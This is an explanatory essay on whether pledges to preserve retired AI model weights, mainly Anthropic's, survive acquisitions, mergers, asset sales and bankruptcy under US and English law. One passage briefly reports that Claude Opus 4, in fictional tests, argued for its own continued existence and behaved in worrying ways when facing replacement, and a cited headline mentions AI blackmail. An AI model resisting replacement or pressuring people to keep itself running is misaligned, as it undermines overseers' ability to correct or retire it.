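# Making promises to preserve AI model weights bind later owners and bankruptcy estates

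## The pledges, the weights and the ways ownership can change

The weights of an AI model are the numerical parameters set during training, and they are stored as files. Someone who has these files, the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model reads) and the inference code that runs it can start the model again long after its developer withdrew it. Developers withdraw models regularly because each one on offer ties up computing capacity. Withdrawing a model leaves its files intact, but once the last copy of them is deleted, nobody can rebuild the same model from a description of it.

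Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has publicly promised to keep the weights of its retired models. A promise of this kind is a preservation pledge. A developer that makes one may later be bought, merge with another company, sell off property or go bankrupt. Any of these events can bring the weights to a successor, meaning any person or company that comes to hold them after the developer that made the pledge. Whether the successor must keep them depends on ordinary commercial and property law. For Anthropic, that is chiefly the law of the United States and, on corporate matters, the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated. English law differs on some points.

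### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made the fullest pledge in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use "moving forward", for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic gave four reasons. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement; some users value particular models; researchers can still learn from old models; and models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.

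Anthropic promised to keep weights, but not to keep the tokenizer or the inference code, hold more than one copy, check the files for decay or let anybody run them. Yet its stated aim, to be able "to make past models available again", would also require the software. The words "moving forward" may limit the whole promise or only the part about internal models. Anthropic also committed to interviewing models about their retirement and storing a report of each interview alongside the weights. It was only "exploring" whether to keep selected models open to the public and whether to give past models some means of pursuing their interests, and it declined to commit to acting on the preferences models express.

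Eleven weeks later, on January 22, 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have and which it uses in training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). As of June 2026, the wellbeing passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* repeats the pledge with two changes. Anthropic will keep the weights for as long as it exists "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. It will also "try to find a way" to preserve them if it ceases to exist.

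The exception for legal duties changes little, since a court order would have overridden the 2025 promise anyway. The words "such as" before the example matter more, because they leave room for other extreme cases that Anthropic has not named. For the time after the company ends, Anthropic promised only to try to preserve the weights, and it named no recipient, fund or method. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic is less careful and lists "the fact that model weights aren't deleted" among the things it can tell Claude about its situation. Anthropic treats the constitution as overriding its other guidance for Claude, but that governs how the company trains and instructs its models, not what it owes to outsiders. Anthropic also says the constitution is not a "rigid legal document" and expects to revise it. The 2025 announcement, despite its gaps, is a better place to look for an enforceable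 duty.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the time limit in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, an essay in his AI newsletter. He praised the pledge as going beyond anything he had seen from other developers, but repeated an objection he agreed with: if the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic, the weights remain at risk and the models' fortunes become tied to the company's. He thought it practical for Anthropic to commit to arranging for others to take over the weights and hold them until someone could safely release them.

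Anthropic's own description of the pledge as "a small and low-cost first step" supports him on cost. Storage that is cheap for a developer should be cheap for an archive, though an archive would also have to match the developer's security. The time limit is also in tension with the first of Anthropic's reasons, which was the hope that the pledge would make retirement less alarming to a model like Claude Opus 4. In fictional test scenarios, that model argued for its own continued existence and behaved in worrying ways when the testers left it no other recourse. But a model that cares about its weights, and knows that they are safe only while Anthropic survives, has a reason to care about Anthropic's commercial survival as well. People can reject all of this reasoning and still want the files kept. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes as calling the talk of model welfare "bizarre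 science fiction", is entirely in favor of archiving weights.

Anthropic has since repeated the pledge without changing it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it had retired that model on January 5, 2026, but would keep it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers. It said it was not committing to do the same for every model. The sentence about weights was still on Anthropic's website, unchanged, in August 2026.

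On October 26, 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Drudge Retort's *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People*, an aggregator's excerpt from a longer article, quotes a risk factor telling investors that concern about AI sentience could lead the company to "elect to adopt policies, safeguards or limitations" beyond what the law requires. A preservation pledge is a policy of that sort, and a board can ordinarily drop a policy it has chosen to adopt. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Willison (2026) reproduced that purpose from charter documents running to 2024 as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for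 the long term benefit of humanity". This adds little protection, because a company could maintain advanced AI in this sense while deleting every obsolete version of it.

### What other developers have said

OpenAI's closest comparable statement is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. When the company withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, he wrote that OpenAI would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" to give to historians some day, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported. The post reads like a farewell, concerns only one model and gives no period for keeping the weights.

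Users of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, have asked for a firmer assurance. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners first asked for the model back, then narrowed their demands. At the end of July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization called on OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under an open license, or at least to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October 11, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

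A successor may also reject the reasons for a pledge. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes two opposing positions. Microsoft rejected the idea of AI welfare in a code of conduct for its AI, published on September 14, 2026, while Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. A buyer with Microsoft's view might still keep old weights for research or for history, but it would have no welfare reason to do so. A pledge that depends on the goodwill of the weights' owner is weak if that goodwill depends on a contested belief.

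### Weights as property

Property law developed around things that only one person can hold at a time. A museum that sells a painting no longer has it. But anyone with access to a file of weights can copy it exactly, and the copy runs as well as the original. A company can therefore sell weights and still hold them, and it can delete its own files without destroying the model so long as a copy survives elsewhere. Copying makes preservation cheap, but it also makes the duty to preserve hard to define, because an obligation attached to one copy does not obviously apply to the others.

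The law mostly gives a developer a right to keep other people away from its weights. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means. The unreleased weights of a commercial model fit this description well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors hackers might reach its proprietary data, including its models. A retired model's weights can still have economic value, because they can reveal how a developer builds its newer models and a competitor could train its own model on the old one's output. One of the GPT-4o campaigners, quoted by 量子位, complained that OpenAI considers the model old enough to retire and yet valuable enough to lock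 up for ever, but the two positions are legally compatible.

Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does, so anyone who holds a copy of the weights for safekeeping has to accept a duty of confidence. Trade secret law does not require the owner to preserve the weights, so the owner may destroy them.

American courts readily treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated them as property under the constitutional rule against taking property without compensation. English courts have been more reluctant, and tend to protect confidential information by enforcing duties of confidence against particular people. In *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014) the Court of Appeal refused to let a database manager hold back a publisher's database as security for unpaid fees, because that kind of lien requires possession of something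 tangible. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has since confirmed that a thing may be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, had in mind assets such as crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. Model weights probably fall outside that category, because the files can be copied endlessly.

Whether copyright protects model weights is even less certain. American copyright covers original works of authorship. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that originality requires at least a little creativity, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the author must be human. Engineers choose the training data and the architecture, which favors protection, but an optimization procedure sets each number, which counts against it. In English law, section 9(3) of the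 Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. American law has no equivalent. The British government has consulted on removing the provision, and a court would first have to decide whether a table of parameters is a literary work. A careful arrangement for preserving weights should work whether or not copyright exists in them.

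Retired weights may be stored on hardware the developer does not own, because large developers rent much of their computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the S-1, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These computing contracts do not show where the retired weights are stored. If a developer does keep them on rented storage, the cloud provider owns the drive, the developer owns the secret, and access depends on somebody continuing to pay for the account. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider close an unpaid account and erase its contents after a notice period,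 so weights could be lost without any change of ownership.

### Rights against a person and rights against a holder

A contract right is a right against a particular person, while a property right in a thing can be asserted against whoever holds the thing, including people who never agreed to the right. Suppose a developer signs a contract with a university to keep a model's weights for fifty years, but in the tenth year sells all its copies to a buyer who doesn't know about the contract and deletes them. The university can sue the developer for breach of contract and may recover money if it can prove a loss. It has no contract claim against the buyer, who promised it nothing. If the university had held a property right in the weights, it could have asked a court to order the buyer not to delete them.

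People can put almost any lawful promise into a contract, but they have much less freedom to create property rights. Property rights burden people outside the agreement, so courts in both countries largely confine them to established types. Land law has servitudes, which are rights and restrictions that bind later owners who never agreed to them, but it is doubtful that anything similar can attach to a set of files. Anthropic's pledge gives no one a property right. It is at most a contract, and even that is open to dispute because Anthropic made the pledge to the world at large.

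### Three ways of buying a developer

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company itself by buying its shares. The company remains the same legal person, so it still holds the weights and is still bound by its contracts and other obligations. But the buyer can appoint new directors, who can abandon any policy that the law does not oblige the company to keep.

Anthropic's public offering is a large sale of shares, but it does not replace the company that made the pledge. Buyers on the stock exchange also cannot easily take control. In Mowshowitz's account of the share structure, a single Class F share, entrusted to the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, though founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' share will eventually expire,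 ending the protection it gives against a purchaser.

A developer may also become one of several subsidiaries in a corporate group. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that SpaceX owns the developer xAI. A parent company is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's obligations, but it can direct the subsidiary to transfer property to another company in the group. If a parent moved the weights this way, the company that made the promise would no longer hold them, and the transfer might not be announced.

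A merger combines two companies by operation of law. Under section 259 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the surviving company takes on all the property and all the "debts, liabilities and duties" of the company that disappears. A binding duty to keep weights would pass to the survivor even if the merger agreement did not mention it. Many American acquisitions instead use a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a new subsidiary and merges it into the target. The target survives with a new owner, much as it would after a share purchase. English law has no merger procedure in common use for domestic companies, so an English buyer normally acquires the shares, through either an offer to shareholders or a court-approved scheme of arrangement.

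An asset sale is the hard case because the buyer chooses which property to take and the contract lists the obligations it assumes. The seller keeps the rest. American courts recognize exceptions. A buyer can inherit the seller's liabilities if it expressly or impliedly assumed them, if the deal is in effect a merger, if the buyer merely continues the seller's business under a new identity, or if the parties arranged the sale to defraud creditors. Courts developed these exceptions mainly for unpaid creditors and injured customers who wanted money. A claimant who wanted a buyer to preserve model weights would be asking for something unusual, and would first have to show that the seller had a binding obligation to preserve them. English law has no general doctrine of this kind, although Parliament has made particular obligations follow a business. Under regulations made in 2006, employees' contracts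 pass to whoever takes over the business, but no such rule exists for weights.

Because files can be copied, a developer can sell its weights in an asset sale and still keep a copy. But the buyer of a trade secret will usually want the seller to destroy its remaining copies, since the secret is worth less if two companies have it. A developer that agrees to this breaks its own pledge at the moment of sale, while it still exists, and the only exception it might be able to rely on is "extreme cases". To keep its pledge, it would have to reserve an archival copy in the contract or require the buyer to take over the duty to preserve the weights. Bankruptcy sales have their own rules, which can favor the buyer further.

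### When the lifetime of a company ends

"The lifetime of Anthropic as a company" could mean the period in which the legal entity exists, Anthropic carries on its business, or Anthropic remains independent. These periods are the same if nobody buys the company, but they can end at different times after a transaction. The table shows the position under the narrowest legal reading.

| Event | Who holds the weights | Who owes any binding duty | Has the developer's legal existence ended? |
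|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | The developer | The developer | No |
| Reverse triangular merger | The developer | The developer | No |
| Merger into another company | The surviving company | The surviving company | Yes, as a separate company |
| Asset sale | The buyer, and the seller if it keeps a copy | The seller, unless the buyer assumes the duty or an exception applies | No |
| Conversion to another legal form | The same entity | The same entity | No |
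| Dissolution | Whoever receives the property | The company, until its winding up is complete | Yes, in stages |

If Anthropic merged into another company, Section 259 would transfer the duty to the surviving company. But the duty Anthropic described lasts only for Anthropic's lifetime, and the merger would end its separate existence. The survivor could accept that it inherited the promise and argue that the promise expired with the merger. A claimant would answer that Anthropic's business continues within the survivor, and that no reader in 2025 would have thought a change of corporate paperwork could end the pledge. That seems the better reading of an informal public statement, but the text doesn't settle the question.

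After an asset sale, a seller that has given up its models, staff and name can remain a valid Delaware corporation for years if it files its reports and pays its franchise tax. On the legal reading, its lifetime continues and so does the pledge, though the company may have no weights left to preserve and no money to pay damages. A company can end up in a similar position without selling its assets. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI, including two of its three founders, and licensed its models, while Inflection carried on as a company. On the business reading, a lifetime might end in such a deal even though the shareholders kept their shares and the company kept its files.

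Under Delaware law, a corporation that converts into another form of entity remains the same entity, and a new name or a new holding company above it does not change its identity. Reorganization therefore raises relatively few difficulties for a pledge. Under section 278 of the Delaware statute, a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years to settle its affairs and dispose of its property, but not to carry on its business. The pledge arguably still applies during that period, but the people in charge have good reason to stop paying for storage. In England, any property a company still owns at dissolution passes to the Crown, which may disclaim it. A court can in some circumstances restore the company to the register within six years, but that would not recover deleted weights.

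The phrase "at minimum" allows Anthropic to preserve the weights for longer but doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Anthropic would have to act on the constitution's undertaking to "try to find a way" before it ceases to exist, while it still holds the weights and can pay someone else to keep them. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing.

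## What happens to model weights when their owner goes bankrupt

A developer that runs out of money before arranging for anyone else to keep its weights will probably end up in a federal bankruptcy court. The judge would have "virtually no" earlier bankruptcies of AI assets to use as guidance, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis. The best-known case, the liquidation of the company behind the app-building business Builder.ai, began in Delaware in June 2025 and was mostly about alleged fraud. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues note in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that press reports had questioned whether human programmers were doing the work that the company credited to AI.

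Courts would therefore apply the general rules of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the United States Code). When a company files under Chapter 7, a trustee sells its property and divides the money among its creditors. A company that hopes to survive, or to sell itself as a working business, files under Chapter 11. Its managers normally stay in charge and have nearly all the powers of a trustee, including the power to sell the weights.

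### How the weights enter the estate

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property passes into an estate that the trustee administers for the creditors. Under section 541 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2011), the estate includes all the company's "legal or equitable interests" in property, "wherever located and by whomever held". The company's weights therefore enter the estate whether they are stored on a rented server or in its own building. Section 542 of the U.S. Code, *Turnover of Property to the Estate* (2023), requires a cloud provider that controls estate property to hand it over to the trustee, unless the property is of inconsequential value or benefit to the estate.

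Model weights should not be excluded from the bankruptcy estate just because they are a new kind of asset. In 2023, a New York court ruled in the bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius that stablecoins were estate property that the company could sell, according to *§ 363*, a digest of rulings from the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, but *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that a failing company may have cut the security spending on which trade secret protection depends.

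The estate generally gets no better rights than the company had. If an archive already owns a copy of the weights, that copy stays outside the estate. If the company held property in trust for someone else, only the legal title enters the estate. A preservation pledge gives nobody a property right, so it doesn't keep the weights out of the estate.

### Two bids for the same weights

*Property of the Estate*, a chapter from a legal treatise, describes the trustee's primary role as collecting and distributing the property of the estate. In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the trustee must also promptly turn that property into money. The trustee's job does not include preserving model weights for the benefit of historians or the models themselves.

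Under section 363(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the trustee must give notice and allow a hearing before selling property outside the ordinary course of business. Courts look for a sound business justification, a benefit to the estate, good faith and adequate notice, according to Campbell (2026) in *"Free and Clear" Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation*. ABI's digest reports that a Texas court reviewing a trustee's agreement in 2024 applied a "sound business judgment" test. This test gives the trustee a good deal of discretion.

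Suppose two buyers bid for everything a bankrupt developer owns. One offers $40 million and intends to delete the retired models. The other offers $38 million and promises by contract to keep them for fifty years. Creditors have claims of $200 million, and no lender has a security interest. Before costs, creditors would receive 20 cents on the dollar from the higher bid and 19 from the lower. If the developer had made only a public pledge to preserve the models, and nobody can prove a loss from its breach, the trustee should take the $40 million.

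The comparison changes if an archive had a contract with the developer and can prove that it would lose $5 million if the weights disappeared. Its claim is part of the $200 million. Under the $40 million bid, the archive receives $1 million and the other creditors share $39 million. Under the $38 million bid, the buyer takes over the duty, the archive has no claim, and the other creditors share $38 million. They are only $1 million worse off, and a preserving bid of more than $39 million would pay them more than the $40 million bid.

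An archive would find it hard to prove that loss, because it earns nothing from storing files it may not use. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that operates as a penalty.

Trustees sometimes accept less money for a reason that matters to creditors, such as doubt that the higher bidder can pay. Courts also take some account of wider interests. In 2022 an Illinois court approved a sale that offered the best chance of keeping a food business open and its staff employed, but according to ABI's summary, the court also found that the sale was in the creditors' best interests. The accepted purposes of Chapter 11 include saving jobs but not saving obsolete models, and a trustee who gave up $2 million to save models over the creditors' objections would probably lose. If the creditors who bear the loss agree to it, the judge has much less reason to refuse.

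Because model weights can be copied, a bankruptcy trustee may be able to both sell and preserve them. Suppose a bidder offering $40 million would let an archive keep a sealed copy in return for $200,000 off the price. The archive could store and check the copy but could not run or release it except on stated conditions. If the archive pays the estate slightly more than $200,000 for the copy, creditors receive more than they would from a sale to the bidder alone, which gives the trustee a business reason to preserve the weights. The archive would need to have the money and a lawyer ready, since bankruptcy sales often take only weeks.

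Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts a bankrupt company's sale of personal information if the sale would violate its privacy policy. The rule grew out of the Toysmart case and later applied to 23andMe. The Code has no similar rule for promises to preserve model weights.

### Selling free and clear of other people's rights

Buyers pay more for property that nobody else can claim. Section 363(f) therefore lets a trustee sell property free and clear of another party's interest in it if any of five conditions holds. The conditions matter mainly to an archive that claims a property right in the weights, such as a servitude, since a contract alone would not bind the buyer anyway.

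| Condition for a free and clear sale | How it would apply to a right to have weights preserved |
|---|---|
| Other law permits a sale free of the interest | Met if the right would not bind the buyer outside bankruptcy, for example because the buyer did not know of it |
| The holder consents | Some courts treat silence after proper notice as consent |
| The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the property | Irrelevant unless the right takes the form of a security interest |
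| The interest is in bona fide dispute | Easy to meet while it remains unsettled whether such a right can exist |
| A court could compel the holder to accept money instead | Depends on whether the usual remedy for a breach is an injunction or damages |

The fourth condition seriously weakens any new kind of property right. A trustee would only have to prove that there is a genuine dispute about whether servitudes on model weights can exist, and legal scholars would disagree about that. Under section 363(p), the party claiming the interest has to prove that it is valid. A statute that plainly created the right, or a judgment from before the bankruptcy, would remove most of the doubt.

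The case law on land is more encouraging on the fifth condition. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), a federal appeals court refused to let a trustee sell a plot free of a restrictive covenant, because Indiana law would not have made the neighbors accept money instead. But courts can read the condition broadly. According to ABI's digest, a New York bankruptcy court found it satisfied in 2025 because a foreclosure sale could have forced holders of interests in a hotel lease to take money. An archive that wants to rely on this condition should therefore avoid putting a price on the loss of the weights. That conflicts with the advice for the two bids, where a fixed sum gave the archive a claim worth counting, so whoever drafts the contract has to decide which protection matters more.

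The term "interest" is also broad. In the bankruptcy of Trans World Airlines, the federal appeals court covering Delaware held in 2003 that employees' travel vouchers and discrimination claims were interests in the airline's property, so the buyer took the airline free of them. A sale order might therefore extinguish an archive's right even if the archive had avoided calling it a property interest. Campbell argues that privacy duties, regulatory obligations and some non-assignable rights may not count as interests. That reasoning would help most if a statute or regulation required the weights to be kept.

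The holder of an interest can also ask for protection before the sale. The court must then prohibit the sale or set conditions that adequately protect the interest, under section 363(e) of Title 11 of the U.S. Code. The forms of protection listed in section 361 include cash payments and replacement liens, which suit lenders. An archive would have to persuade the judge that only a condition requiring preservation would adequately protect its interest.

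*Precision Industries, Inc. v. Qualitech Steel SBQ, LLC* (Rovner 2003) shows why the archive must ask for protection before a sale. Precision had leased land at a steel mill for a dollar a year and built a warehouse there. It knew that the mill was being sold free and clear and did not object. Another part of the Code lets tenants stay on when a bankrupt landlord rejects their lease, but the court held that the sale under section 363(f) had ended Precision's right to occupy the land. It observed that Precision could have requested protection beforehand. Other courts disagree. Jones Day's *Sale "Free and Clear" Does Not Extinguish Sublessee's Right to Remain* (2012) reports a Virginia ruling in favor of a subtenant. Tenants sometimes lose even though Congress wrote a special rule for them, so an archive, which has no such rule, should assume that it will lose if it does not ask for protection.

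An appeal after the sale would probably come too late. Under section 363(m), a successful appeal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court suspended the sale during the appeal. The buyer could also delete the weights on the day it received them, and a court could not restore them afterward.

Some buyers would have reason to do so. A free and clear order can protect a buyer from claims over what the bankrupt developer did. But *The New Distressed Asset*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that such an order does not cover infringement through the buyer's own use of a model trained on unlicensed material. A buyer that wants only the newest model may see the older ones as a source of lawsuits.

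### Rejecting a contract to preserve

Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company's trustee either assume an executory contract, which means performing it in full, or reject it. A contract is executory if both sides still have substantial duties under it. An agreement under which a developer stores weights and an archive pays an annual fee would qualify.

Rejection counts as a breach that took place just before the bankruptcy. The archive can claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors, but it cannot make the trustee keep storing the weights. In the example above, it would receive 20 cents for each dollar of damages it could prove.

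However, rejecting a contract does not revoke rights the company has already granted under it. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a clothing maker had licensed its trademarks to a distributor and then rejected the license in bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held that the distributor could keep using the marks because rejection counts only as a breach of the contract. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to a dealer that leases a photocopier to a customer and promises to service it. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the lease, the servicing stops, but the customer can keep the copier for the rest of the term.

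If an archive already has a copy of a model's weights and the right to keep it, the developer's rejection of their contract in bankruptcy should leave the copy where it is. The archive loses only what the developer still had to provide, such as software updates, money for storage or copies of later models. If the developer had only promised to deliver a copy later, the archive has only a claim for damages. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code gives licensees of intellectual property further protection.

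A promise to preserve weights may survive if the developer reorganizes under Chapter 11 and keeps them. A confirmed plan releases the company from its old debts, but a right to a court order counts as a debt only if the breach also gives rise to a right to payment. In *In re Udell* (1994), a federal appeals court relied on this rule to let an injunction enforcing a promise not to compete survive. An archive could argue that the rule also protects a promise to preserve, because money can't replace deleted weights. It would still need an enforceable contract, and its argument would be weaker here too if the contract set a fixed sum for breach.

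A bankrupt developer may have built its model on weights licensed from another company. If the license is non-exclusive, it often cannot pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, do not even let a bankrupt company keep such a license if it could not transfer it. License terms commonly require the licensee to delete its copies when the license ends. A licensor that withholds consent could therefore cause the loss of a model that the bankrupt company spent years adapting.

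### Abandonment and unpaid storage

Under section 554 of the U.S. Code, *Abandonment of property of the estate* (2023), the trustee may abandon property that is burdensome to the estate or of inconsequential value to it. Property that the company listed in its filings also goes back to the company if nobody has dealt with it when the case closes. After a Chapter 7 liquidation, that company is a shell without staff or money.

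Retired weights are good candidates for abandonment. Baker Donelson notes that models lose value rapidly as newer ones appear, so a bidder may pay millions for the current model and nothing for its predecessors. A developer may also have described all its models in one line of its filings, or forgotten some of them. Unlisted property stays in the estate even after the case closes, which can cause trouble years later. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, when members of the rap group 2 Live Crew tried to reclaim the copyright in their albums, the court had to consider a bankruptcy that one of them had filed some twenty years earlier, because nobody in that case had mentioned his right to reclaim it.

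The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which cost roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud list prices. But the same cloud account may carry millions of dollars in unpaid charges for computing. To keep the account, the trustee would have to assume the whole contract and pay the overdue charges, which no sensible trustee would do just to preserve old weights.

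If a bankrupt company stops paying its cloud provider, its model weights could be erased without anyone deciding to delete them. The bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from taking or interfering with estate property, so the provider should not erase the account at once. In Chapter 7, however, a contract that the trustee has not assumed within 60 days counts as rejected unless the court extends the time. The trustee may not know that the weights are there, and the engineers who did know left when their salaries stopped. The provider can ask the judge to lift the stay, or wait until the trustee abandons the account or the case closes. Its software then erases the files under the standard procedure for unpaid accounts.

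Anyone who wants to prevent this has to appear in the case early, ask the court for notice of every filing, and offer to pay for moving the files. A trustee who expects no money from the retired weights has little reason to refuse a modest offer for a copy, unless the buyer of the newer models objects. The developer should give the archive a list of its models and where they are stored while the business is still financially healthy, so that the archive knows which files to ask for.

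The law may limit a trustee's ability to abandon the weights of a dangerous model. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a case about toxic waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of state laws designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A state with rules on securing powerful models might use this ruling to stop a trustee from leaving their weights in an unguarded account. But the trustee could also remove the hazard by securely deleting the weights, which would cost less than storing them securely, so this limit on abandonment could speed up their loss.

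### Clauses triggered by insolvency

A developer might try to avoid this with a clause that gives its weights to an archive as soon as it becomes insolvent. The US Bankruptcy Code generally overrides such clauses. Under section 541(c)(1), property enters the estate despite any provision that depends on the company's insolvency or bankruptcy and causes a "forfeiture, modification, or termination" of its interest. Section 363(l) lets the trustee sell the property despite such a provision. Without these rules, a company could arrange for its best assets to go to a favored party when it failed, leaving its other creditors with nothing.

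The rule clearly covers a clause that transfers the developer's only copy. It is less clear whether the rule covers a clause that gives the archive an additional copy, because the developer still has its files and the archive can argue that the developer has forfeited nothing. The trustee would answer that a trade secret is a right to exclude others, and that letting in another holder modifies that right. The archive has the better argument if the copy is sealed, though the court would have to accept a new argument.

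Courts do enforce some clauses that mention insolvency. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a decision not to make insurers pay a man's defense costs, because the policy had a bankruptcy exclusion, according to ABI's *§ 541(c)(1)*, another part of the same digest. The case is of little use to an archive, because the exclusion limited what the policyholder bought, whereas a clause transferring weights takes away something the developer already owns.

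The law firm Baker Donelson recommends that customers of AI companies negotiate an escrow, in which a neutral agent holds the model weights and must release them if the developer becomes insolvent. Another firm, Spencer Fane, expects litigation over insolvency clauses in AI bankruptcies, so drafters should avoid relying on one where another trigger would work. For example, a contract could require the developer to deliver a copy of each model when it retires the model, or even at first release, since neither event is tied to the developer's finances.

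English courts reach a similar result through the judge-made anti-deprivation rule. The rule invalidates an arrangement that puts a company's property out of its creditors' reach because the company has become insolvent. In *Belmont Park Investments v BNY Corporate Trustee Services* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a clause in a financial deal that gave investors priority over a Lehman Brothers company if that company defaulted, because the parties had agreed to it in good faith for commercial reasons and had not meant to evade insolvency law. A New York bankruptcy judge had refused to enforce the same clause a year earlier, although American courts later allowed similar ones under an exception for financial contracts.

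A developer would have trouble bringing an archive within *Belmont Park*. The investors in that case had supplied the money that paid for the disputed assets, while an archive would receive the developer's own property, probably for nothing. Even if the developer wanted only to save the weights, a court might infer an intention to keep them from creditors if insolvency triggered the transfer. The English rule does not apply when property passes for a reason other than insolvency, so delivery on retirement is the better choice in England as well.

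### Undoing earlier gifts

Early delivery avoids the rules on insolvency clauses, but a trustee can sometimes reverse a transfer made before the bankruptcy. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets the trustee undo a transfer made within two years before the filing if the company made it with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The trustee can also undo a transfer made without that intent if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in financial trouble. Financial trouble includes being insolvent, becoming insolvent through the transfer, being left with unreasonably little capital, or expecting debts it could not pay.

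The federal look-back period is two years, but section 544(b) also lets the trustee use state law, which usually reaches back four years, including in Delaware and California. Where the federal government is a creditor, a separate part of the U.S. Code allows six years for many claims. Failed companies often owe federal taxes, and several bankruptcy courts have let trustees rely on the government's longer periods. In England, the period for a transfer at an undervalue is normally two years before the insolvency, but there is no such fixed period if the company's purpose was to put property beyond its creditors' reach.

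The date of the gift can be uncertain too. Under section 548(d)(1), a transfer takes place only when the recipient's right is secure against a later good-faith buyer from the company. If that has not happened by the time of the bankruptcy, the law treats the transfer as made immediately before the filing. An archive that physically holds its own copy has a good argument that the transfer is complete. A right over a copy that stays with the developer is more exposed, because there is no public register to record it in. A trustee could therefore argue that such a right, even if granted ten years earlier, falls within the two-year lookback period.

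The protection for charitable gifts doesn't help companies. The U.S. *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* shields some donations, but only those that a "natural person" makes in cash or financial instruments. A company that donates model weights meets neither condition. Even individual donors get limited protection. An ABI article describes the exception as narrowly tailored and notes that it does not cover actual fraud. In another case ABI reported, a judge found churches liable for almost $1.4 million despite the Act.

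A gift of weights may still be hard to challenge because it takes so little from the creditors. Section 548 is meant to stop a company from depleting its estate, according to a paper from the Southeastern Bankruptcy Law Institute (SBLI), and the usual remedy is to return the property or its value. A developer that gives an archive a copy loses only exclusivity, and the size of that loss depends on what the archive can do with the copy. The trade secret might be worth nothing to a buyer if the archive could run the model or publish the weights, but if the copy is sealed, the buyer has to worry only about a leak. If a retired model would sell for $3 million with no outside copies and $2.9 million with a sealed copy in an archive, the gift would cost creditors $100,000, which the archive could offer to pay to keep the copy.

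A trustee might still press the archive to delete its copy so that the buyer can be promised exclusivity. The archive's best defense is evidence from the time of the gift that the developer could pay its debts. An appraisal of the copy would also help, as would a record of anything the developer received in return, such as secure backup storage. Anthropic's cash reserves put it in a good position to make such a gift now, although a trustee would point to its much larger computing commitments. Money for the archive's running costs is more vulnerable than the copy, because giving money away directly reduces the developer's assets.

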